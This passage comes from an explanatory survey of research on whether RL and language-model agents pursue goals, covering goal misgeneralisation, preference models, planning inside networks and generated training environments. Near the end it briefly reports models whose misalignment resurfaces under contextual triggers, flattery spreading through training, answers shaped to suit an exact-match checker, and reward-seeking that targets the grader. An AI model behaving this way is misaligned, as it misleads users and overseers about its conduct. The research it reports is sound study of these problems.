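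The agents also died on purpose when it was useful. At one point the dragon got stuck, and all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes so that the game would reset the dragon. Dead players in Minecraft return to their beds, so the agents lost little by dying. They treated survival as a means and gave it up when it didn't serve the objective, as we would expect if the goal came from the instruction and not from a general attachment to staying alive.

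### Text or system?

On one reading, the goal exists only in the text, so removing the text removes the goal. Replacing "discover diverse things" with a request for a compass changed what Voyager made, whereas replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, or using Gemini without SIMA 2's training, mainly changed how much the system achieved. The end of the dragon hunt also fits this reading. The players ran about 100 programs an hour until the dragon died, then only 56 in roughly a day of further activity. Faldor and colleagues do not describe what those 56 programs did, and the agents may simply have judged that they had finished. But players who had come to value mining or building would still have had plenty to do.

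On the other reading, the system as a whole pursues goals, wherever they are stored, just as a forgetful shopper who relies on a list is still shopping for milk. The model, the notes and the loop that keeps calling the model kept up the pursuit for 27 hours, which none of them could have done alone. This reading also covers Voyager's goal of a copper sword, which came from the model's weights and became text only when the task setter wrote it down.

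Both readings fit most of what the agents did, but they can lead to different predictions about an edit. Suppose the researchers had changed the dragon paragraph to "build a village" after ten hours and left the notes alone. If the goal was only in that paragraph, the agents should have switched at once. If they had kept collecting blaze powder, the next steps in their notes would have been keeping the old goal active. If the researchers had then deleted the notes too and the agents had still headed for the dragon, the goal would have been coming from their weights, perhaps because so much writing about Minecraft treats the dragon as the way to win.

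The first reading is better supported as an account of where these agents' goals come from, but the second is more useful for predicting how long the goals will persist and what it takes to redirect them. Notes that agents write for themselves and each other can preserve an instruction long enough to matter for the risk argument. Anyone who wants to change such a system's goal by editing text has to find every copy of the instruction, including those in the chat and the shared memory.

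## What do agents pursue when training no longer settles it?

Some agents, such as VPT, get no instructions that researchers could edit. To find out what such an agent pursues, researchers can train it in settings where two outcomes always occur together, then test it in settings where they can occur separately. These tests can reveal goal misgeneralisation, as when the maze network ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

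### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known test uses CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places within reach, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, and it generally ignored the coin.

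The success rate alone would not show whether an agent is pursuing the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since an agent that ignores the coin can still run into it. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, instead of the coin.

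CoinRun's training levels were varied, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the ordinary agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, training had given the agent no reason to learn to detect the coin, so it never rejected the coin in favour of something else.

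The agent's behavior in another game resembles Ngo's suggestion that agents might come to pursue resources for their own sake. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained where chests were twice as common as keys. When keys were twice as common as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory, which an agent that wanted keys in order to open chests would have no reason to do.

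### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It earned reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

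The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles, losing more and more reward, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its past rewards, so if it had been pursuing whatever earned reward, it should have stopped following after a few penalties. It had never met an unreliable partner in training, and it seems to have learned simply to follow.

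### 108 agents and 276 pairs

These tests compare one intended goal with one rival. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young measured agents' preferences among 24 objects. They trained agents in generated 8-by-8 mazes, each containing one goal object. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible goals.

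They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. (They left out blue in the second stage because it would have mirrored red.)

For the tests, the researchers added the color green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. None of these 108 agents had seen two objects together in training, so training had not settled how they should choose.

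Brown and Young tested whether the choices were consistent with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If an agent's scores are 300 for a red cross, 100 for a red ring and −100 for a blue plus, it should choose the cross over the ring with probability 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or 76%, and the ring over the plus equally often. It should then choose the cross over the plus 91% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses.

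The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This average also includes 190 further agents, many of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The researchers set the score for reaching nothing to zero, and most objects scored below that. So the agents' choices among objects were fairly consistent, but they did not chase everything they saw.

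Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But diamonds had less influence, and an agent trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red things. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue things and diamonds.

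The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained first on another red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. When the goals had nothing in common, reversing the order made little difference.

### A simple model of how preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. The method tracks ten numbers, which determine how much the agent values each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. The value v of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and the probability that the agent goes to the object rather than to nothing is e^v/(1 + e^v). The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers to make the agent more likely to reach its goal, until the goal's value reaches a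 fixed level.

A simplified version shows why order matters. Suppose every feature starts at 0, training stops when the values of the goal's colour and shape add up to 1, and the two share each increase equally. Training on a red ring gives red 0.5 and ring 0.5. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross. This leaves red at 0.75, ring at 0.5 and cross at 0.25. In the opposite order, cross ends at 0.5 and ring at 0.25. If the goals were instead a blue ring and a red cross, which share no feature, all four features would end at 0.5 in either order.

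The full method also lets some features gain value faster than others and training on one feature change the value of another. The fitted strength was 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red's higher strength explains why the agent trained on a red diamond learned more about red than about diamonds.

The method predicted the choices of all 298 agents using one set of 57 fitted parameters. Its average error, measured as a divergence between predicted and actual choices, was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.09 for fitting separate scores to each agent's own choices. A version that ignored the first stage of training had an error of 0.20, while one that used both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full method. So an agent's earlier goal matters a good deal for predicting its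 choices, but the order of its goals usually matters much less.

### A preference for crosses, or a good detector of crosses?

Consistent preferences suggest that these agents have more than erratic habits outside training. The agents also had to find their way through new mazes to the objects they chose. But consistency is a weak test for goals. If a network has learned to head for whatever most strongly activates a single detector, and crosses activate it more than rings do, its choices will fit a set of scores. It could "prefer" crosses only because they are easier to detect. Black objects had the least influence, and the maze walls were also black, which suggests that visibility matters.

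Shard theory would describe such a preference as an influence that a familiar sight activates. Whether it also counts as a goal depends partly on what the agent is responding to, and a study of an apparent preference for colour shows that this can be misjudged. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it gave colour more weight than shape.

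In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. The agents saw each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line, which looks like a preference for shape. But others, whose training differed only in the random seed, chose the gem.

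The agents' choices seem to depend on which color channel each had happened to rely on. On a black background, about as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse. How strongly agents preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the red line and the yellow gem. Some agents didn't fit this pattern. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

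These agents still moved competently through their mazes rather than wandering. Their perceptual bias determined which object they treated as the target. Saying that they valued yellow is therefore misleading, but the bias doesn't show that they had no goal.

Brown and Young used one random seed per agent, so nobody knows how often an agent's preferences would recur if it were retrained, although many of their agents had similar training. They could train new agents with the same objects drawn in different colour channels, or with rings that stand out more than crosses. If the new agents didn't prefer crosses, the original preference would have depended on how the objects looked to the network rather than on anything the agent sought in a cross.

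### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Langosco and colleagues use a formal measure to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a reward. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere.

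MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that works in degrees, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a goal expressed as a utility function U, the definition amounts to

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

Here π is the agent's actual policy and |A| is the number of actions available. The comparison policy π_β favours actions that lead to more utility, and β sets how strongly. At β = 0 the policy acts at random, and at very high β it always takes the best action. "Maximum entropy" means π_β is as random as it can be for its level of success, so it builds in no other assumptions about the agent.

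Suppose a mouse can go left or right and cheese lies on one side. The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best comparison policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. For random choice it is log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that ignored the cheese would score 0. (A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it.)

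We can apply MEG to a version of CoinRun with a single choice, left or right. If the coin is always on the right in training and the agent always goes right, it scores 0.69 for "reach the coin" and 0.69 for "go right". In a test where the coin is on the left half the time, the score for "reach the coin" falls to 0, while the score for "go right" stays at 0.69. MEG can identify the better explanation only if the test includes situations where the two goals require different actions.

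The tester also has to think of the right goal. Someone who tested only whether the agent pursued the coin would conclude that it had no goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, rather than proof that there is none. However, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes.

Even a high score doesn't show how the agent works, since a table of habits that always leads to the cheese scores as high as a planner. For an agent with a goal input, the utility function has to include the instruction, so the measure doesn't by itself distinguish an instructed goal from an intrinsic one. Scores for different tasks are also hard to compare, because tasks with more decisions allow higher totals. In a small grid world, enlarging the target region lowered the score of an optimal policy because more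 policies did well on the task.

MEG also gives a low score to an agent that tries hard but lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. An agent that measures blocks badly can still score well if it builds the best tower its measurements allow. This comes closer to measuring effort, but it requires a separate test of each relevant ability.

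### Does variety remove the wrong goal?

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests that a small amount of the right variety is enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this directly in three small maze games. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its rival required different behaviour, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The table adds CoinRun for comparison.

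| Game | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share of separating levels needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin | Right end | 2% was enough; smaller shares not tested |
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese | Top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese | Dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and pursued the rival goal on the others, because doing so barely lowered their average return. If cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000 and the best possible return in a level is 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average return can therefore produce that agent, however many different mazes it has seen.

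Abdel Sadek and colleagues then chose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the method repeats those levels. They proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralise badly on any mixture of the available levels. In the corner game, all their regret-based methods worked when separating levels made up 1% of the training levels, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed.

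Their best method worked at every nonzero share of separating levels they tested, but it used a program that calculated the best possible return for each level, which developers seldom have. With returns estimated from the agent's own experience, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys. When there were no separating levels, regret could help only if the program that edited levels could create some. This kind of training is already in use for generalist agents. AdA's developers also favoured tasks on which the agent seemed to fall short, although they did so to make learning faster.

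The wrong goal can also disappear gradually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze and found that, as the share of separating levels rose or the training method improved, agents went to the cheese in more of its possible positions. An agent partway through this change might pass a test that uses only a few positions and still head for the corner in others. In a similar grid, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found long periods of steady behaviour separated by rapid changes, so a stable preference may still change with more training.

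The clearest evidence that unwanted behaviour can stay hidden comes from language models. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly much more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless examples made such models look better in standard tests, but contextual triggers brought back the same broad misbehaviour. This is weaker evidence about agents in mazes, because the language models' training data still included the bad examples, whereas training on levels that separate two goals penalises pursuing the wrong one.

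That difference also helps explain why early preferences persisted in Brown and Young's agents. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross never lost reward for liking blue diamonds, because its second set of mazes had none. Agents trained on more features also tended to pursue more objects. So variety can add preferences if nothing in the new tasks conflicts with the earlier preferences.

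None of these maze and platform-game agents had a goal input. In XLand, the goal formula keeps changing, so training should penalise and remove many fixed preferences. But Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every kind of diversity an agent will need, since many features of the world stay fixed during training. The household robot might train in thousands of kitchens where clearing the table never does any harm. Adding more such kitchens would not remove a preference for bare tables, so the developers would have to include some where clearing the table lost reward.

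## Do the networks plan and represent goals inside?

Behavioural tests can't fully distinguish an agent that plans from one that has only learned habits, because a large enough set of habits may also cover each new test. Researchers can learn more by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action.

### Reading and editing activations

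A probe is a small model, trained separately to predict some fact from a network's activations. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k, and it picks the answer with the highest score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations. Suppose a network has only two activations, currently (1, 2), and a probe has learned the weights (1, 1) for "the agent will push a box right from this square" and (2, 0) for "the agent will never push a box from here". The scores are 3 and 2, so the probe predicts that the agent will push a box right from this square.

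A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers edit the activations and watch what the agent does. In the example, adding (2, 0) gives (3, 2), which changes the scores to 5 and 6 and the probe's output to "never". If the agent stops pushing boxes from that square, those activations were helping to control it, but if its behavior doesn't change, the probe had probably found information the agent doesn't use. The analysis of the XLand agents' internal states used probes but did not include this test.

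### A puzzle with no way back

The most detailed evidence of planning inside a trained agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 generated levels by ordinary reinforcement learning. The network had memory and ran its three recurrent layers three times before each move, but it had no built-in planner. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a design that simulates future moves.

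Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. A planner should cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time. To test whether more time helped, they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept receiving the same image. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The skills view predicts little benefit from extra time, so the result counts against that view. But information spreads gradually across the grid in this kind of network, and the extra steps might only have helped the agent take in the whole board.

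### Fifty steps ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and probed it. One probe was used to predict which way a box would next move from each square. It predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

Edits based on this probe changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time, or 82.5% if the researchers counted any alternative direction that wouldn't obviously trap the box. A second probe read the agent's own future steps fairly well, but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the broader count. Because a probe can read a network's plans without giving researchers control over them, a probe alone is weak evidence. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

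The agent also had a habit of walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. The plan read by the probe improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving the agent six idle steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Training seems to have reinforced the circling because it gave the network time to finish its plan. That is hard to explain if the network only looks up a response.

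### Closing the short route

Working at the same time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited plans in levels they had designed for the purpose. One of their interventions went as follows:

1. They trained a probe to read, from the 32 activations for each square in a given layer, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, or "never".
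2. They built levels with all the boxes and targets in one region, which the agent could reach by a short path or a long one. Left alone, it took the short path.
3. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short path.
4. They added the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long path, and stopped once the agent had stepped there.
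5. They counted a success only if the agent took the long path and solved the level.

In a second version, they used a probe for box movements to steer a box along a longer route to its target. Each version used 25 hand-made levels in eight orientations. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | Same, untrained probe | Box takes long path | Same, untrained probe |
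|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits marked only the first square of the long path, and the network supplied the rest. The box version is stronger evidence, because an agent can follow a corridor by habit, but to turn a box round a corner it has to walk to another side of the box and push from there. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a new route after the edit, so the edit had changed the plan as well as the next move. But these levels were simple, and the results from untrained probes varied widely. The edits worked less often in experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues on hard levels.

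Bush and colleagues also examined the network at 50 points early in its training. It began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This makes it less likely that the extra time merely helped it perceive the board.

### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), explains much of how the network builds its plans. The network's layers contain 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, high values mark squares that a box or the agent will leave in a certain direction. Erasing the memory in all the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory in 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

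Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network first marks short pieces of path next to the box and next to the target. Its weights then extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls contribute negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it. If neither route is erased, each suppresses the other where they meet at the box, and only the slightly stronger one remains active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

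In 2024, the team concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by comparing several plans. The competition between routes is a reason to revise that conclusion, though the comparison is crude because these channels don't measure a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

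Taufeeque and colleagues call the network an example of a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned search that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. This seems fair if extending and pruning routes counts as search. The weights that extend a path also encode how a push changes a box's position. The network plans with this model of how boxes move, whereas Richens and colleagues left open whether an agent uses such a model to plan.

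The Sokoban agent learned to plan in one game with one kind of goal, so planning doesn't require training on many kinds of task, although it may require many layouts. When Guez and colleagues trained agents on only 1,000 levels, those agents solved a smaller share of their own training levels than agents with larger training sets did. The Sokoban results support the claim that training can build a search procedure, but weaken the claim that this requires a wide range of goals.

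### Moving the cheese without moving it

A planner needs a destination, and the maze network that sometimes ignored its cheese shows how a network can represent one in a form that researchers can edit. Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through this network, where 32,768 activations form 128 grids that correspond to positions in the maze. In 11 of the grids, high values marked the position of the cheese.

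When they set a single activation in one of these grids to +5.5, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They also replaced all 11 grids with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

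The edits only partly controlled where the network went. Mini and colleagues scored this control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight to the chosen square. The average score was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a score of 0.647, the network would walk straight to a square ten moves away only about 1% of the time. The edits were less effective for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also carry information about its position.

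Mini and colleagues then tried to change the network's attraction to each destination. When they subtracted the difference between its activations with and without cheese, it went to the cheese much less often. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it go there more often, and applying both edits together produced both effects. This suggests that at least two partly separate influences act on the same moves, as shard theory would predict, rather than a single stored goal that is either the cheese or the corner.

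It is less clear that the first edit weakened a desire for cheese. Mini and colleagues found that it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Writing a false position into the 11 grids may also have changed the network's perception without changing its goal.

### Networks trained on many tasks

Researchers have only begun to apply these methods to agents with a goal input. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, studied networks that steer towards whichever object the input specifies, and searched for the weights each task needed. In a simple grid world, about 97% of the weights in use were used for every task and 1.6% for only one. About four-fifths of those single-task weights connected the goal input to the rest of the network.

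That is roughly what we would expect from goal-conditioned competence, with shared machinery and a small component that selects the goal. But the tasks differed only in the colour of the object to collect, so the shared part could be a general planner or a single learned behaviour of approaching coloured squares. An underwater simulation gave similar percentages, but the full network performed poorly there.

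In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran the closest experiment to editing a robot's goal. They recorded a robot policy's activations during one task, then inserted them while the policy faced a different scene with a different instruction. The policy π0.5 repeated the path from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. If the activations had represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene. On a real arm, the researchers moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres, and in all 50 trials the arm went to where the object had been.

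Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy runs motor programs tied to fixed positions. But they inserted the recorded activations into two late layers of π0.5's 18-layer action network. We would expect those layers to represent movements whether or not an earlier part of the network had planned them. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so the policy could adjust to at least that change.

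Their edits to the part that processes images and language are more informative about goals. With the instruction left blank, an edit at the positions where the instruction would have been restored the choice of task in four of five policies. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. This fits the view that the goal comes from outside, since the record of it sits where the instruction enters. (Other edits affect only the manner of moving. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed features such as speed and direction.)

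Learning to copy behaviour can also produce internal signs of goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained to predict recorded behaviour without subgoal labels. Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 50% of the time from the middle of the network onwards, up from 30% in earlier layers. A network trained to copy behaviour may therefore track what a demonstrator is trying to do, but these probes don't show that it uses this information to act.

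Language models are harder to edit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* probed GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through mazes written out as text. The probes recovered a coarse map with approximate positions for the agent and its goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about the maze. But copying in activations from a maze with the goal elsewhere changed the model's choices only when the researchers did it in every layer at once. Editing single layers, at the positions from which the probes had decoded the map, had no effect.

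### Carrying a goal into another game

None of these experiments shows a network carrying a goal from one game to another. The target squares in Sokoban are relevant only to a network that pushes boxes, and the cheese grids mark a place in one kind of maze. A generalist agent could represent a separate target for each of a hundred games without having any common way to represent its goals.

Researchers could test for a goal representation shared across games in an agent that plays several games from typed instructions. In the first game, they would record the agent's activations in the same scenes under two instructions, "go to the campfire" and "go to the river", and average the difference. They would then add this difference to the agent's activations in a second game, with a blank instruction and a wall between the agent and the nearest campfire. They would need to make the edit before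 the layers that encode movements and compare its effect with that of random edits of the same size.

An agent with a shared representation of goals should go round the wall and stop at the fire. One that replays movements should set off along the path from the first game, and one with separate targets for each game should do nothing in particular. To check whether the edit changes only what the agent perceives, the researchers could repeat it with the instruction "stay away from campfires". The agent should avoid the spot if the edit only makes it register a fire that isn't there, but approach a real fire despite the instruction if the edit sets a goal.

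Even a clear success would show only that the agent can adopt a goal that someone puts into it. To look for an intrinsic goal, researchers would have to find a goal representation that stays active across many games while the instruction is blank or names something else, and then remove it. If the agent stopped returning to the outcome represented there but still followed other instructions as well as before, that outcome had been the agent's own goal.

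## What does the evidence imply for larger training runs?

Developers of language-model agents have adopted DeepMind's method from XLand. A program generates environments and tasks, another program checks whether the agent succeeded, and training favours tasks from which the agent can still learn. The environments are now shops, search engines and file systems instead of rooms with coloured spheres, and the agent starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

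### Two thousand worlds made of databases

The pipeline in *Agent-World* (2026) takes real themes from sources such as product documents and descriptions of existing software tools. A language model collects data on each theme from the web, then writes tools for reading and changing the data. The pipeline keeps tools that compile and pass more than half of their tests. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

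One of its methods starts with a solution and builds a task to fit it. A program chooses a random sequence of tools from an environment, favouring steps where one tool needs another's output, such as creating an order and then looking up its details. It runs the sequence and records the result, which becomes the answer key. A language model then writes a request that the sequence would satisfy, without naming the tools. Between rounds of training, the system finds tasks the agent does badly and generates more like them.

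Average scores on a selection of tool-use benchmarks rose with the number of training environments, as in *EnvFactory*. People outside the project made these benchmarks, so this is a harder test than XLand's, where one generator made most of the training and test tasks.

Training in generated environments can also transfer to real ones. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues built simulated search engines for general web, financial and scientific questions. Agents trained in these simulations did as well on the live web as agents trained on it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained entirely in simulation scored highest among open research agents on 9 of 10 benchmarks.

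The number of environments is a crude measure of variety, though. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* proposes measuring how different two environments are by the largest difference in observations that an agent could get by acting the same way in both. If no way of acting produces a difference, the two count as the same environment for the agent, even if their code differs.

### Better checks or more worlds?

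Terminal agents work by typing commands into a computer. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* that reinforcement learning teaches these agents few new skills, where a skill means getting a single step right, such as installing a package. Pretraining and imitation supply most of these skills. Reinforcement learning mainly shapes patterns that span several steps, such as inspecting files before changing them, checking the result, or giving up on an approach that keeps failing. These patterns determine which skills the agent uses and in what order.

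Yao and colleagues tested how well the presence of individual skills and the patterns each predicted success. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Individual skills scored about 0.55. The patterns scored 0.64 before reinforcement learning and 0.74 after it. These correlations don't establish that the patterns affect success. For example, an agent may repeat a command because it is already stuck.

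They also examined a public collection of about 15,000 environments and found at least one fault in more than 60% of them, such as a weak check or a task description that didn't match the check. They removed these, along with tasks that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve in two attempts, which left about 3,500. They also penalised the agent for repetitive loops. On average, these changes made the gains from reinforcement learning about twice as large on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. This shows that an agent can learn more from fewer environments if the checks are better, but not that variety is unimportant, because the recipe changed several things at once.

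This is a modern version of the skills view, and is less pessimistic than the comparison of Gato to a games console. Terminal agents seem able to use a skill learned for one goal to achieve another, much as an agent might stack blocks to hide a ball. But human writing about computers already contains many such combinations that they could learn from.

Higher scores can also come from quite superficial changes. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) split each attempt between a trained search agent and its untrained predecessor, with each controlling some of four jobs: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries and extracting the final answer. It tested all 16 ways of dividing the jobs to measure how much each job contributed to the improvement. Writing queries never accounted for more than 15%. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, less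 of the improvement came from reasoning and more from extracting the answer. Since the score required an exact match, part of the improvement may have come from learning to give answers in the form the checker accepted.

### Traits that spread without earning reward

Training can also spread traits that the reward doesn't target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The trait's average level T then changes by

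ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. A training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and that of every other answer by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24%. The equation is the same whether the reward was for flattery or for something else that accompanied it.

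Soubki and colleagues first trained a toy policy on 512 prompts, with 16 possible actions for each. The trait was never part of the reward, but it became more common when it accompanied high-quality actions and less common when it accompanied low-quality ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer. Only correct answers earned reward, and the suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The equation closely tracked changes in how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model.

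This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the equation follows from the definitions and needs the probabilities after each step, so it can only attribute changes after they happen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts to forecast changes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, using how common a behaviour is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With one learning constant fitted on a single run, the method predicted improvements in different parts of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. It also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

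### Does variety favour strategies that work everywhere?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

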